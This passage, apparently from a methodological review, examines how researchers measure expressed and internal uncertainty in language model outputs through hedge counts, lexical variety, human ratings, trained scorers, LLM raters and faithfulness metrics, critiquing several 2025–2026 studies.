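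Sampling settings affect the distinct-trigram ratio because they determine how a program picks each word from the model's probabilities. The main setting is temperature. If two possible words have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 69% and 31%, and at 0 the program always picks the more probable word. Low temperatures therefore tend to make text more repetitive, and once the text enters a loop there is little randomness to break it. Some systems also apply a repetition penalty, which makes words less probable once the model has used them. This can raise the ratio regardless of the model's uncertainty. Ratios from two systems are hard to compare unless the settings match.

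### The effect of length

The longer a text is, the more of its words and phrases have already occurred, so variety falls with length even if the writer's habits stay the same. A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. If a writer picks N items at random from V equally likely ones, the expected number of different items is

V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)^N).

The table applies this to one writer who picks words from a stock of 1,000 and another who picks trigrams from a stock of 50,000.

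| Items in the text | Type-token ratio (1,000 words) | Distinct-trigram ratio (50,000 trigrams) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.990 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.906 |

Real writers use some words far more often than others, so repetition starts sooner, but the pattern is the same. Length also affects the distinct-trigram ratio, though much less than it affects the type-token ratio. Almost any short answer has a distinct-trigram ratio close to 1, so the measure is nearly useless there. For traces of thousands of words, the effect of length may be as large as the differences a researcher hopes to find. As with raw hedge counts, an apparent sign of uncertainty may come only from the length of the text.

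One remedy is a fixed window. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, averages the type-token ratio over a sliding window of 500 tokens and also computes each measure of variety on the first 1,500 tokens of every paper. The first 1,500 tokens cover 41% of a typical paper from 1982 to 1995 but only 15.5% of one from 2018 to 2026. This could be a serious drawback for reasoning traces, since a trace that starts to loop near the end would look normal. A sliding window covers the whole text but can't detect repetition over distances longer than itself. If a model goes through the same 400-word argument three times, a 100-word window will miss almost all of the repetition. Averaging over a sliding window also works for trigrams, and more than one window size is worth trying.

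Another remedy is to compare texts of similar length. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) built classifiers to tell AI-written answers from human ones, using 22 features that included bigram and trigram repetition rates, the type-token ratio and the density of hedging words. Because AI answers tend to be longer, the researchers paired each human answer with an AI answer within 20% of its word count. Otherwise, a classifier could have done well just by learning length. Studies that compare right answers with wrong ones run the same risk.

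Researchers can also adjust for length by including it in a regression that estimates how a feature differs between right and wrong answers. Most use the logarithm of length, assuming that each tenfold increase in length changes the feature by the same amount. In the table above, the second tenfold increase has a larger effect than the first. The type-token ratio falls by 0.32 and then by 0.53, and the distinct-trigram ratio falls by 0.009 and then by 0.084. Some of the length effect can therefore remain after the adjustment, especially if wrong answers are much longer than right ones.

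### Tests against confidence

No published study appears to have tested the distinct-trigram ratio as a measure of a model's uncertainty. The closest test uses two-word sequences. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three models before and after instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet studied how lexical variety relates to stated confidence or calibration.

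They measured internal confidence from the probabilities p that a model gave to the M options of a multiple-choice question:

uncertainty = −Σ p log p / log M.

This measure is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if the options are equally likely. For each question, they also sampled five explanations of at most 100 tokens and computed the proportion of distinct two-word sequences across all five.

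Tuning made the models more confident in all nine comparisons, which covered three question sets. Variety rose in three comparisons and fell in six, though it should have risen in all nine if uncertainty makes text repetitive. On a set of common-sense questions, Mistral-7B's uncertainty dropped from 0.736 to 0.268 and the variety of its text rose from 0.719 to 0.750. On the school science questions, it also became more confident, but its variety fell from 0.701 to 0.673.

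Length accounts for part of these changes, because the explanations grew longer after tuning. Proskurina and colleagues repeated the common-sense comparison using only questions on which both versions chose the same answer, and cut each pair of explanations to the length of the shorter one. The drop for Qwen2.5-7B shrank from 0.034 to 0.001, while the rise for Mistral grew from 0.031 to 0.050, as expected if the extra length had been hiding part of it.

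This is weak evidence against a link, because tuning changes a model's style as well as its confidence. A better test would check whether a single model's least certain answers are also its most repetitive. Pooling the five explanations also makes the measure harder to interpret, since explanations of the same answer naturally share phrases. Proskurina and colleagues measured this overlap separately, and the explanations became more alike in all nine comparisons. This pattern is consistent, but measuring it requires several outputs per question, which removes one of the main advantages of a surface feature.

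### Tests against correctness

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, tested whether repetition and variety differ between right and wrong reasoning traces. The traces came from an earlier public dataset covering six openly available reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and two versions of gpt-oss. There were two tasks: H-ARC, which involves working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid, and Cortes, which involves judging relations between items. Each model attempted each problem once, with settings that nominally selected the most probable token at every step.

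Wang measured hedges per 1,000 characters, the five-word repetition rate and the type-token ratio, and fitted this regression to each:

feature ~ correct + log(words) + model + problem.

The coefficient on "correct" estimates how a feature differs between right and wrong traces after adjusting for length, model and problem. A negative coefficient means that wrong traces had more of the feature. Adjusting for length is essential because wrong H-ARC traces were typically more than twice as long as right ones.

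| Feature | H-ARC (95% interval) | Cortes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges per 1,000 characters | −0.435 (−0.69 to −0.18) | −0.817 (−2.45 to 0.82) |
| Five-word repetition rate | +0.016 (−0.002 to 0.034) | −0.074 (−0.10 to −0.05) |
| Type-token ratio | −0.004 (−0.007 to −0.001) | +0.041 (0.02 to 0.06) |

On Cortes, wrong traces were more repetitive, with a repetition rate 7.4 percentage points higher and a type-token ratio 4.1 points lower. On H-ARC, both differences have the opposite sign. The difference in repetition could be chance (p = 0.09). The difference in type-token ratio is less than half a percentage point and narrowly misses significance after correction for Wang's eight tests. Using repetition as a sign of error, as the Cortes results suggest, would therefore not help on H-ARC and might do slightly worse than chance.

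The Cortes result is based on few errors. Each model got five to eight problems wrong, so at most 48 of the 348 traces were wrong. In contrast, most H-ARC traces were wrong (1,390 of 1,637). Notation may explain some of the difference between the tasks. Language models usually receive grid puzzles as rows of digits, and copying a grid produces repeated sequences whether or not the answer is right. Wang did not test this explanation.

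The hedging coefficient is negative on both tasks, but the interval on Cortes includes zero and positive values. All of these coefficients concern correctness. Each model attempted each problem only once, so we can't measure how consistent its answers were across attempts or use that consistency to test whether repetition tracks internal confidence.

### Hedging can rise while variety stays the same

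Hedging and variety also don't always change together in ordinary prose. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, had teams of five AI agents write business reports about 43 gaming laptops. Each laptop got one report from a team whose manager could only comment and another from a team whose manager could send work back for revision up to twice. Both teams used the same models in the same roles.

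Reports from the teams with the stronger manager had 53% more hedges per 1,000 words than reports from the other teams (5.03 compared with 3.30), counted with a lexicon of 69 entries. The average report was just over 1,000 words long in both groups. The moving-average type-token ratio, with a window of 100 words, was 0.814 for the stronger manager's teams and 0.818 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). MTLD, a second measure of variety, is roughly the average number of words a text runs before its type-token ratio falls to 0.72. It was 186 for the stronger manager's teams and 189 for the others (p = 0.65).

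The extra hedges came from revision. In the 31 runs where the writer produced a second draft, hedging rose from 3.50 per 1,000 words in the first draft to 5.45 in the second. Variety fell slightly on the moving average, from 0.820 to 0.815. This drop was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but the change in MTLD was not.

Measures of variety barely respond to hedging. A 53% increase in hedges adds only about two per report. Each word belongs to at most three trigrams, so two more hedges affect about six of the thousand or so trigrams in a report and change its distinct-trigram ratio by less than 0.01. Even a text with a hedge in every sentence can score close to 1 if its wording varies.

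The rise in hedging may not reflect greater doubt. The product and the models were the same for both drafts, and Agachan and colleagues think the writer softened its claims to comply with the manager's criticism. They acknowledge that their lexicon can't distinguish justified caution from evasion.

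## Checking the counts against what readers understand

A hedge count measures expressed uncertainty only if it tends to be higher for texts that readers find less certain. Careful matching doesn't guarantee this, but a researcher can test it by having people rate how certain a few hundred sentences sound and comparing the ratings with the counts.

### Running the test

The sentences given to readers should come from the outputs that the researcher plans to score. Some should contain no listed hedge, because doubt that the lexicon misses can only appear in those sentences. If 1,000 of 10,000 sentences contain a listed hedge, a random sample of 200 would include only about 20 of them, so it is better to draw 100 sentences with a listed hedge and 100 without.

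If readers judge 80 of the 100 sampled sentences with a hedge to be uncertain, the lexicon's precision is 80%. If they also judge 5 of the 100 sampled sentences without a hedge to be uncertain, the whole collection contains about 800 uncertain sentences with a hedge (80% of 1,000) and 450 without one (5% of 9,000). The lexicon's recall, the share of uncertain sentences that contain a hedge, is therefore about 64% (800 of 1,250). Calculating recall directly from the sample counts (80 of 85) would give 94%, which is much too high because the sample underrepresents sentences without a hedge.

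The instructions need to tell raters to judge how confident a sentence sounds, not whether it is true. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had people rate sentences on a slider from 0 (very uncertain) to 100 (very confident), and told them to consider only word choice and tone and ignore factual correctness. Each survey of 105 sentences included five that trained raters had already scored, and the researchers rejected the whole survey if at least three of those five ratings were far from the trained raters' scores. Showing raters the preceding sentence also helps, because they may then see that a "might" is only polite.

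People often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had 129 people judge which of two texts sounded more certain, and alpha was only about 0.25. Averaging over several raters reduces the noise. If alpha is roughly the correlation between two raters, the reliability of an average over k raters is

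reliability = k × alpha / (1 + (k − 1) × alpha).

With an alpha of 0.25, the average rating has a reliability of 0.63 for five raters and 0.87 for twenty. Even a perfect measure of expressed uncertainty would then correlate with the five-rater averages at only about 0.79, the square root of 0.63. A hedge count that correlates with those averages at 0.6 therefore reaches about three-quarters of the expected maximum.

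### Sorting the errors

The last step is to read the sentences where the count and the ratings differ most, and to record a cause for each. These invented examples show the main types of error:

| Type of error | Example | Count | What a reader understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Nobody would call this definitely safe." | one booster | doubt about safety |
| "May" as permission | "Visitors may bring their own food." | one hedge | a rule |
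| "Could" as ability | "She could read music at the age of four." | one hedge | a plain fact |
| Hedge over a whole sentence | "I think the bridge opened in 1932, cost ten million pounds and replaced a ferry." | one hedge, if "I think" is listed | doubt about three claims |
| Politeness | "You might want to save your work first." | one hedge | firm advice |
| Reported speech | "The minister said that taxes would probably rise." | one hedge | the minister's doubt, not the writer's |
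| Doubt without a listed word | "Your guess is as good as mine." | nothing | the writer doesn't know |

Some of these errors are easy to reduce. For example, adding "nobody" to the list of negations removes the false booster. But no list can include every way of admitting ignorance, and whether "might" expresses uncertainty or just politeness depends on the situation.

Reported speech also complicates the ratings, because a reader of the example will be sure that the minister made the prediction but unsure whether taxes will rise. The instructions should therefore specify which claim raters should judge.

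Errors matter most when they are more common in some texts than in others. If a tenth of every model's hedges express politeness rather than uncertainty, they hardly affect a comparison between models. But if one model mostly gives advice and another mostly answers trivia questions, politeness alone could make the first look less certain. Researchers comparing models or topics should count the errors separately for each.

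### An audit of emphatic words

Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, audited a list of emphatic words using a language model as the reference instead of human raters. The texts were automatic subtitles of 85 interviews with four public commentators, so they recorded human speech rather than model output. The sentence-level audit covered only one of the four, the investor Ray Dalio.

Chen's list includes "certainly", "clearly", "must", "never" and "everyone". It marked 547 of Dalio's sentences as highly certain because they contained at least one such word. The language model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, classified 135 of these (about a quarter) as hedged and 88 as neutral, so it disagreed with the list on 223 sentences (40.8%).

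In several of Chen's examples, the word list is clearly wrong. When Dalio says he is "never absolutely totally confident", the list counts both "never" and "absolutely" as signs of certainty. It also counts "certain" in "a certain body", where it means "particular". It counts "clear" in "sort of clear" and "everything" in "almost everything" because it can't account for one word weakening another.

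The 40.8% figure is not an error rate for word lists in general. "Never" and "everyone" are doubtful choices for a list of boosters, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva's seven boosters include neither. Chen also told the model to choose "neutral" when unsure, which may explain some of the 88 neutral labels. Human ratings of the same 547 sentences would show how often the model was right.

#### The two correlations

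Chen's main result is about whether Dalio sounds more certain when he is more negative. Chen scored each of 21 months for negative words, such as "crisis" and "debt", and for emphatic words. The correlation between the two scores was 0.851. When Chen instead used the shares of sentences that the model labelled negative and emphatic, the correlation fell to 0.206, which could easily be chance (p = 0.37).

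Both numbers are correlations between negativity and emphasis, not measures of agreement between the list and readers. The gap between them shows that the choice of method can change a study's conclusion. The choice of lexicon mattered little, since LIWC-22's certainty words gave 0.854 and a list of boosters from research on academic writing gave 0.820.

Chen attributes this to serious topics attracting emphatic words whether or not the speaker is certain. But the published formula for the word scores suggests another cause. It divides the month's total matches by the average length of an interview, not by the total length. Suppose every interview has 30,000 characters, 10 negative words and 5 emphatic words. A month with one interview scores 10 and 5, while a month with five interviews scores 50 and 25, even though Dalio speaks the same way in both.

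If Chen's calculations followed this formula, both scores would rise and fall with the number of interviews, which alone would produce a high correlation. The hedge scores fit this explanation because they had a similar correlation with negative words (0.868). The model's scores are shares of sentences, so they don't have this problem. Part of the drop from 0.851 to 0.206 may therefore come from the formula rather than from misread words. The 223 reclassified sentences are better evidence against the list because they don't depend on the formula.

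Chen also compared Doubao with GPT-5.4 on ten samples of 100 sentences and found no significant difference in the average correlations. This result doesn't show how often the two models gave a sentence the same label, and even if they usually agreed, readers might choose different labels.

### Trained sentence scorers

A sentence scorer is a model that rates how certain a whole sentence sounds. It converts the sentence into an embedding and the embedding into a score, and it is trained on sentences with known ratings. With suitable examples, it can learn to score "not certain" and "certain" differently without a hand-written rule for negation.

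In 2021, Pei and Jurgens built an early scorer to measure certainty in science communication. It is based on RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often adapt to score or classify text. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) later used it in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* to score explanations that GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models gave for everyday causes and effects. For each explanation, they added up the scores of the assumptions and the summary. The total therefore depends on the number of assumptions as well as on how certain each one sounds, much as a raw hedge count depends on length.

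Belem and colleagues found that this scorer and a similar one from 2024 were not sensitive enough to detect small changes in wording. They took 400 scientific findings and had two language models edit each one to sound more certain, less certain or equally certain, while changing as little else as possible. Both scorers gave uniformly high scores, which made it hard to tell moderately certain sentences from highly certain ones. Such a scorer may still detect strong doubt, but it is a poor choice for measuring the difference between "suggests" and "shows".

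#### The dataset of Tao and colleagues

Tao and colleagues built a dataset of human-rated sentences to train and test a scorer for short answers. They gave four language models 200 trivia questions with the correct answers and had each model write ten versions of each answer at each of five levels, from high confidence to a refusal to answer. They sampled 10,000 of the resulting 40,000 sentences and collected five slider ratings for each sampled sentence.

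They then discarded about three-quarters of the 50,000 ratings, leaving 12,762. To decide which to discard, they identified raters who consistently gave refusals a score of 0, as instructed. For each of the five levels, they averaged these raters' scores and dropped every rating more than one standard deviation from that average. The test set contains the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings, and each sentence's score is the average of its remaining ratings.

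This filter removes careless answers, but it also removes real disagreement. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that both 30 and 70 could be reasonable ratings for "I believe the answer is apple". The filter also favours sentences that readers understood as they were meant. If a sentence was meant to sound moderately confident but readers found it very doubtful, their ratings would fall outside the range for that level. The test set is therefore probably easier than ordinary model output. The set is also uneven, with 988 sentences at the moderate level but only 64 at the high level and 11 refusals.

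The scorer, which Tao and colleagues call a mapper, uses a small version of RoBERTa and returns a number from 0 to 1. They trained one version on model-written sentences labelled with the intended level (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1) and another on human ratings of sentences left out of the test set because too few of their ratings remained. They compared both with language models that rated the same sentences. In the table, the typical error is the root mean squared error, in points on the 100-point scale. The costs and times are estimates for scoring answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

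| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper, human ratings | 50.7 | 7.1 | near $0 | 1.3 s |
| Mapper, intended levels | 85.2 | 9.2 | near $0 | 1.3 s |
| GPT-5, direct request for a score | 183.2 | 13.5 | $0.53 | 678 s |
| GPT-5, decisiveness prompt | 278.4 | 16.7 | $3.12 | 638 s |
| GPT-5 nano, direct request for a score | 300.4 | 17.3 | $0.02 | 663 s |

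The mapper is cheaper and faster, but the comparison of errors gives it an advantage. The version trained on human ratings used ratings from the same pool of raters, filtered the same way, so it could learn how they used the slider. GPT-5 had no such examples. If GPT-5's scores were all 13 points too high, its mean squared error would be 169 even if it ranked every sentence perfectly. Rank correlations would be a better comparison for a researcher who only needs a ranking.

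The comparison did not include a hedge count, but Tao and colleagues print six rated examples that show where one would work poorly. The two lists from 2026 described earlier give the same counts, shown below, with no boosters in any of the sentences.

| Sentence | Listed hedges | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| "I cannot confirm the specific day, month, and year for that performance." | 0 | 35 |
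| "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021." | 1 | 55 |
| "I would say Zerxus is 6 feet in height." | 0 | 62 |
| "The general consensus is that Cómbita's founding year is 1586." | 0 | 70 |
| "The first meeting between Luce and Graham happened in South Carolina." | 0 | 78 |
| "I'm positive that the founding year of Pajarito, Boyacá, is 1853." | 0 | 90 |

Five of the six sentences have a count of zero, yet their ratings range from 35 to 90, and one of them is the least certain of the six. But six sentences are too few to estimate how much better the mapper would do overall.

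The mapper was trained on one-sentence answers to factual questions, so good results there don't guarantee good results on long answers or reasoning traces. Averaging sentence scores across a long answer would also dilute doubt about the main claim, as the hedging rate does.

### Language models as raters

A general-purpose language model can rate sentences without further training. The researcher gives it a sentence and prompts it for a score based only on the wording. This method is easy to start using, but the prompt has to include rating rules that a model would otherwise learn from a training set.

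Refusals, for example, can get opposite scores from human raters and the decisiveness prompt. Tao and colleagues told their raters to give "I can't answer that" a score of 0. The prompt, which they took from Yona and colleagues, gives a refusal the highest score, 1, because it makes no claim that could be in doubt. Both choices are defensible, but if GPT-5 followed the prompt on the 11 refusals in the test set, those sentences alone could account for about 68 of its mean squared error of 278. Counting refusals separately is safer.

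#### Scores for single texts

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, used Llama 4 Maverick to rate answers from 80 models on a scale from 0 to 1. They checked its ratings on 7,800 sentences of the form "Laura believes it is very likely that their boss owns a blue car", using 13 expressions of probability. It scored the expressions in a sensible order, from "almost certain" down to "highly unlikely".

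However, the rater in this check judged how probable the statement was, while the main study measured how certain the answer sounded. Someone who calls an event "highly unlikely" gives it a low probability but may be very confident that it won't happen. The check also did not measure agreement with human ratings of the same sentences.

In the main study, the rater also tended to give high uncertainty scores to answers that ignored the instructions, even when those answers expressed no doubt. Small models wrote many such answers, and many of these were wrong, so the scores appeared to predict errors well. A researcher can detect this problem by reading the answers with the highest uncertainty scores to see whether they express any doubt.

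Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, compared their raters with people. Their raters were three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and each model scored every sentence three times from 0 to 100. On the sentences that people had rated with a slider, the models' scores and the human ratings had a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, of 0.85.

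This is a strong result for small models that anyone can run, although it takes nine ratings per sentence. But the prompt included example hedges with human ratings from the same dataset, which gave the models some guidance about the scores they were supposed to reproduce. The filter also removed many ratings on which people disagreed. The correlation may well be lower on new sentences with unfiltered ratings.

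The prompt also told the models to score sentences without hedges close to 100. In the examples above, readers gave the plain sentence about Luce and Graham an average of 78 and the one beginning "I'm positive" an average of 90. A model that follows the prompt may therefore give plain and emphatic statements similar scores.

#### Comparing two texts

Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini compare two versions of a text instead of scoring each separately. The procedure has four steps:

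1. The model receives the original and the rewritten version as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which is which.
2. It writes down what makes each text sound certain or uncertain.
3. It chooses one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B".
4. It repeats the comparison with the texts in the opposite order. If the two answers point in opposite directions, the pair counts as a tie.

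Reversing the order matters because language models can favour whichever text comes first. On 240 pairs, the researchers compared the model's answers with the average human judgment using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The model scored 0.47, while a typical person scored 0.34 when compared with the average of the other people. The trained scorer from 2024 scored 0.16 lower than the model (95% interval 0.07 to 0.25).

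Individuals agree so little that beating a typical one is a modest achievement, and 0.47 leaves plenty of room for error. The method also needs two model calls for each pair. Because it requires a second text that makes the same claim, it suits studies of rewriting but can't measure how certain a single answer sounds.

### How small changes of wording alter certainty

Belem and colleagues used this method to study what happens to certainty when language models rewrite text. In one example, a chest X-ray report listed a chronic lung disease as one possible cause of extra space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 (8B) dropped the hedge and attributed the space to the disease. Both versions reported the same finding, but a doctor who read only the new one might treat a disease the patient does not have.

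Five models paraphrased 397 scientific findings and also rewrote them as news. Certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases, depending on the model, and in 44% to 75% of the news versions. These figures include changes rated as slight. The same rater found a change in 23.9% of news texts by human writers about the same findings, although these writers had not received the same instructions.

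In the scientific texts, three of the five models increased certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they decreased it, while the other two did both about equally often. In sentences from X-ray reports, four models mostly increased certainty and Llama 3.3 (70B) mostly decreased it. Repeatedly paraphrasing these sentences made the problem worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 having increased the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five.

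A hedge count would catch only some of these changes. It falls when a model deletes "may", but some news versions sounded more certain because they used stronger verbs such as "discovered". If a rewrite changes "our results suggest" to "our results show", the count stays at zero with either of the two published lists. Anyone who has a model shorten or tidy answers before counting hedges should therefore count them in the originals too. The same caution applies to providers' summaries of reasoning traces, which Belem and colleagues did not test.

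When Belem and colleagues told the rewriting models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original's certainty, the share of scientific paraphrases with a change in certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases also became about as common as decreases, so the average certainty of a large collection might stay about the same even though two in five of its sentences had changed in certainty.

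## Checking whether hedges follow the model's internal confidence

Even if readers agree that "It's probably Canberra" sounds tentative, their ratings can't show whether the model nearly gave a different answer. To find out, a researcher has to estimate the model's confidence in the claim without using the answer's wording, score the wording separately, and compare the two.

### The faithfulness measure

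Yona and colleagues set out the measure that most later studies build on. A language model scored how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1, and 20 further answers gave the confidence in it. They then defined

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over the claims in an answer.

Suppose an answer calls Barack Obama an American politician without hedging, then gives his birth year as 1961 with both "I think" and "I'm not sure". Suppose also that, of 20 further answers, none contradicts the first claim and five contradict the second.

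| Claim | Decisiveness | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American politician | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Born in 1961 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The average gap is 0.125, so faithfulness is 0.875. If the model dropped both hedges, the decisiveness of the second claim would rise to 1, the gap would again be 0.25, and the score would stay the same. The measure penalises too much hedging and too little equally, so readers can't tell from the score alone which occurred.

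Averaging faithfulness over many answers also lets a model that never hedges score well just because the questions are easy. Its decisiveness is always 1, so its average faithfulness equals its average confidence, which could be 0.8. Yona and colleagues therefore sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and gave each bin the same weight. On this score, called cMFG, a model that never hedges gets 0.5.

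The five Gemini and GPT models tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57 when asked questions without instructions to hedge. None hedged, even when their further answers to the same question disagreed. When they were told to hedge if uncertain, the best score was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra on questions about people and things that are often obscure. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence was still weak.

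Even a cMFG of 0.70 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that worded every answer with a decisiveness of 0.5 would score 0.75 without tracking its confidence at all. Newer studies use a variant, cMFG\*, that covers only the range of confidence the model shows, and constant wording can score even higher on it. If a model's confidence is spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9, a constant decisiveness of 0.75 scores about 0.93. Wording that is about right on average can do well on both scores, so a study should also report how strongly wording and confidence correlate.

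A hedging rate is not a probability, so it can't go into the formula directly. A researcher can instead compute a rank correlation between hedging rate and confidence, or look up the model's average confidence when it uses a particular hedge.

### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

A model might use "perhaps" only when it is quite confident. This would mislead readers, but a researcher who knew the pattern could still infer the model's confidence from the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use each hedge at a consistent level of confidence. They defined a hedge's marker internal confidence, or MIC, as the model's average confidence in the sentences that contain it. If "I think" appears in four sentences with confidences of 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, its MIC is 0.8.

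They computed MICs for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets that differed in subject, format and difficulty. The prompt asked for short answers with at most one hedge per sentence when the model was uncertain. Another language model extracted the hedges, and Liu and Cohan treated the absence of a hedge as a marker with its own MIC. They kept only markers that appeared at least ten times, and summarised the results with seven metrics:

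| Metric | What it measures | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| ID-MAE | average error when a MIC predicts the confidence of new sentences from the same dataset | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| CD-MAE | the same error when the MIC comes from a different dataset | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| M-AvgCV | how much one marker's MIC varies between datasets | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| D-AvgCV | how much the MICs of different markers vary within a dataset | 0.08 to 0.29 |
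| MRC | whether markers keep the same order from one dataset to another | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| MAC | whether a marker's MIC is higher on datasets where the model is more accurate | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| MCC | whether a marker's MIC is higher on datasets where the model's cMFG is higher | −0.66 to 0.68 |

The first two metrics are errors on the 0-to-1 confidence scale, the next two are coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), and the last three are correlations.

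The small errors within a dataset don't show that hedges are informative. If a model is nearly always confident, predicting high confidence for every hedge will produce a small error. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest error (0.08), but its markers also differ very little from one another (0.08), and their order is the least stable (0.32).

Errors were larger for every model when the MICs came from a different dataset. For GPT-5, they rose from 0.11 to 0.26. In 12 of the 13 models, a single marker's MIC also varied more between datasets than MICs varied between markers within a dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two figures were 0.40 and 0.29. So the questions a model was answering may be as informative about its confidence as the hedge it chose.

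Most models seemed to rank the markers consistently, with correlations of 0.68 or more. But much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged ones, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B. This gives little support to a lexicon that weights "perhaps" and "probably" differently and uses the same weights on every task. Recording only whether a sentence contains any hedge keeps the more stable part of the signal.

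A marker's MIC also tended to be lower on datasets where the model made more mistakes, and this correlation was above 0.6 in seven models. "Probably" may therefore go with lower confidence on hard questions than on easy ones, so a conversion table made from trivia questions would overstate the model's confidence on harder material. Each correlation uses at most 11 datasets, so the values are rough.

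### Hesitation in reasoning traces

Sampling further answers works poorly for reasoning traces because a model that starts again may take a different route, leaving no matching step to compare. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) kept the trace up to a given step, sampled ten continuations from that point, and had a language model judge how many were consistent with the original step. They did this for at most 20 steps per trace to limit the amount of sampling.

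They also estimated confidence with two other methods, DeepConf and RCC. DeepConf uses token probabilities and gives a high value when the model assigns one next token a much higher probability than the alternatives. RCC combines token probabilities with hidden states and carries doubt from earlier steps into later ones. A language model scored how decisive each step sounded. They applied these methods to seven models and five datasets covering mathematics, science, law, general expert knowledge and puzzles in story form.

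On the same traces, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence varied widely across the three confidence estimates. For whole traces, the rank correlation was 0.63 with DeepConf but only 0.10 with sampling. For single steps, it was 0.45 with DeepConf, 0.21 with RCC and 0.16 with sampling. DeepConf's figures may be higher partly because a hesitant sentence can begin in many ways, which by itself spreads the token probabilities. A claim that hesitation tracks internal confidence should therefore name the estimator, and is much stronger if it holds for more than one.

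Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary models with versions that had received further training on reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1. These are the averages on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions:

| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence (RCC) | Confidence (DeepConf) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after reasoning training | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
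| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B after reasoning training | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

Both models sounded much less certain after training. Llama's internal confidence rose slightly on both estimates. Qwen's rose on one and fell on the other, but the fall was much smaller than the drop in its decisiveness. The trained models' outputs contained more hesitation, self-questioning and corrections, much of which the models may have picked up as a style from DeepSeek-R1's traces. Comparing hedging rates before and after such training would suggest a loss of confidence that mostly didn't happen.

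#### Backtracking

Words such as "wait" and "hmm" may still carry some information about confidence within a single model. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied the points in a trace where a model proposes an answer and then either stops or backtracks. At each point, they had three 32-billion-parameter models rate their confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ratings. The result is a "direction" that researchers can add to the hidden states to make the model more confident or subtract to make it less confident.

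In ordinary traces, the more strongly this pattern was present, the less likely the model was to continue with a backtracking word (rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.68). Adding the pattern after a proposal made the rest of the trace 1,323 tokens shorter on average and removed about four further proposals. Subtracting it made the rest 2,511 tokens longer and added about five. Accuracy changed little either way.

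Cheng and colleagues compared adding the direction with changing the text itself. Replacing a proposal with a confident sentence such as "I am confident that the answer is X" barely reduced backtracking, while adding the direction reduced it sharply. But placing a confident sentence after the original proposal ended more traces than adding the direction did, so wording can affect what the model does next as well as reflect its state.

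This is better evidence about backtracking than about hedges, because the paper shows the effect on hedging only through examples. The result also doesn't show that counting "wait" is a good way to measure doubt about the answer, because most of the backtracking rechecked an answer that never changed. Between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, which the models proposed about five to nine times on average.

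### Internal features that produce hedges

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make it write "might" or "could". They gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles, such as one about a pencil in one of three boxes. The model should say that the pencil *is* in the third box if the text rules out the other two, but only that it *might* be there if the text rules out just one. The model sounded certain in 14% of the puzzles where it should have hedged.

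They used transcoders, trained tools that break a network's computation into separate features, each of which responds to particular kinds of input. They then picked out the 20 features that did most to produce uncertain wording and changed their strength:

- Boosting them at least 2.5-fold corrected 32 of 34 answers in which the model had wrongly sounded certain.
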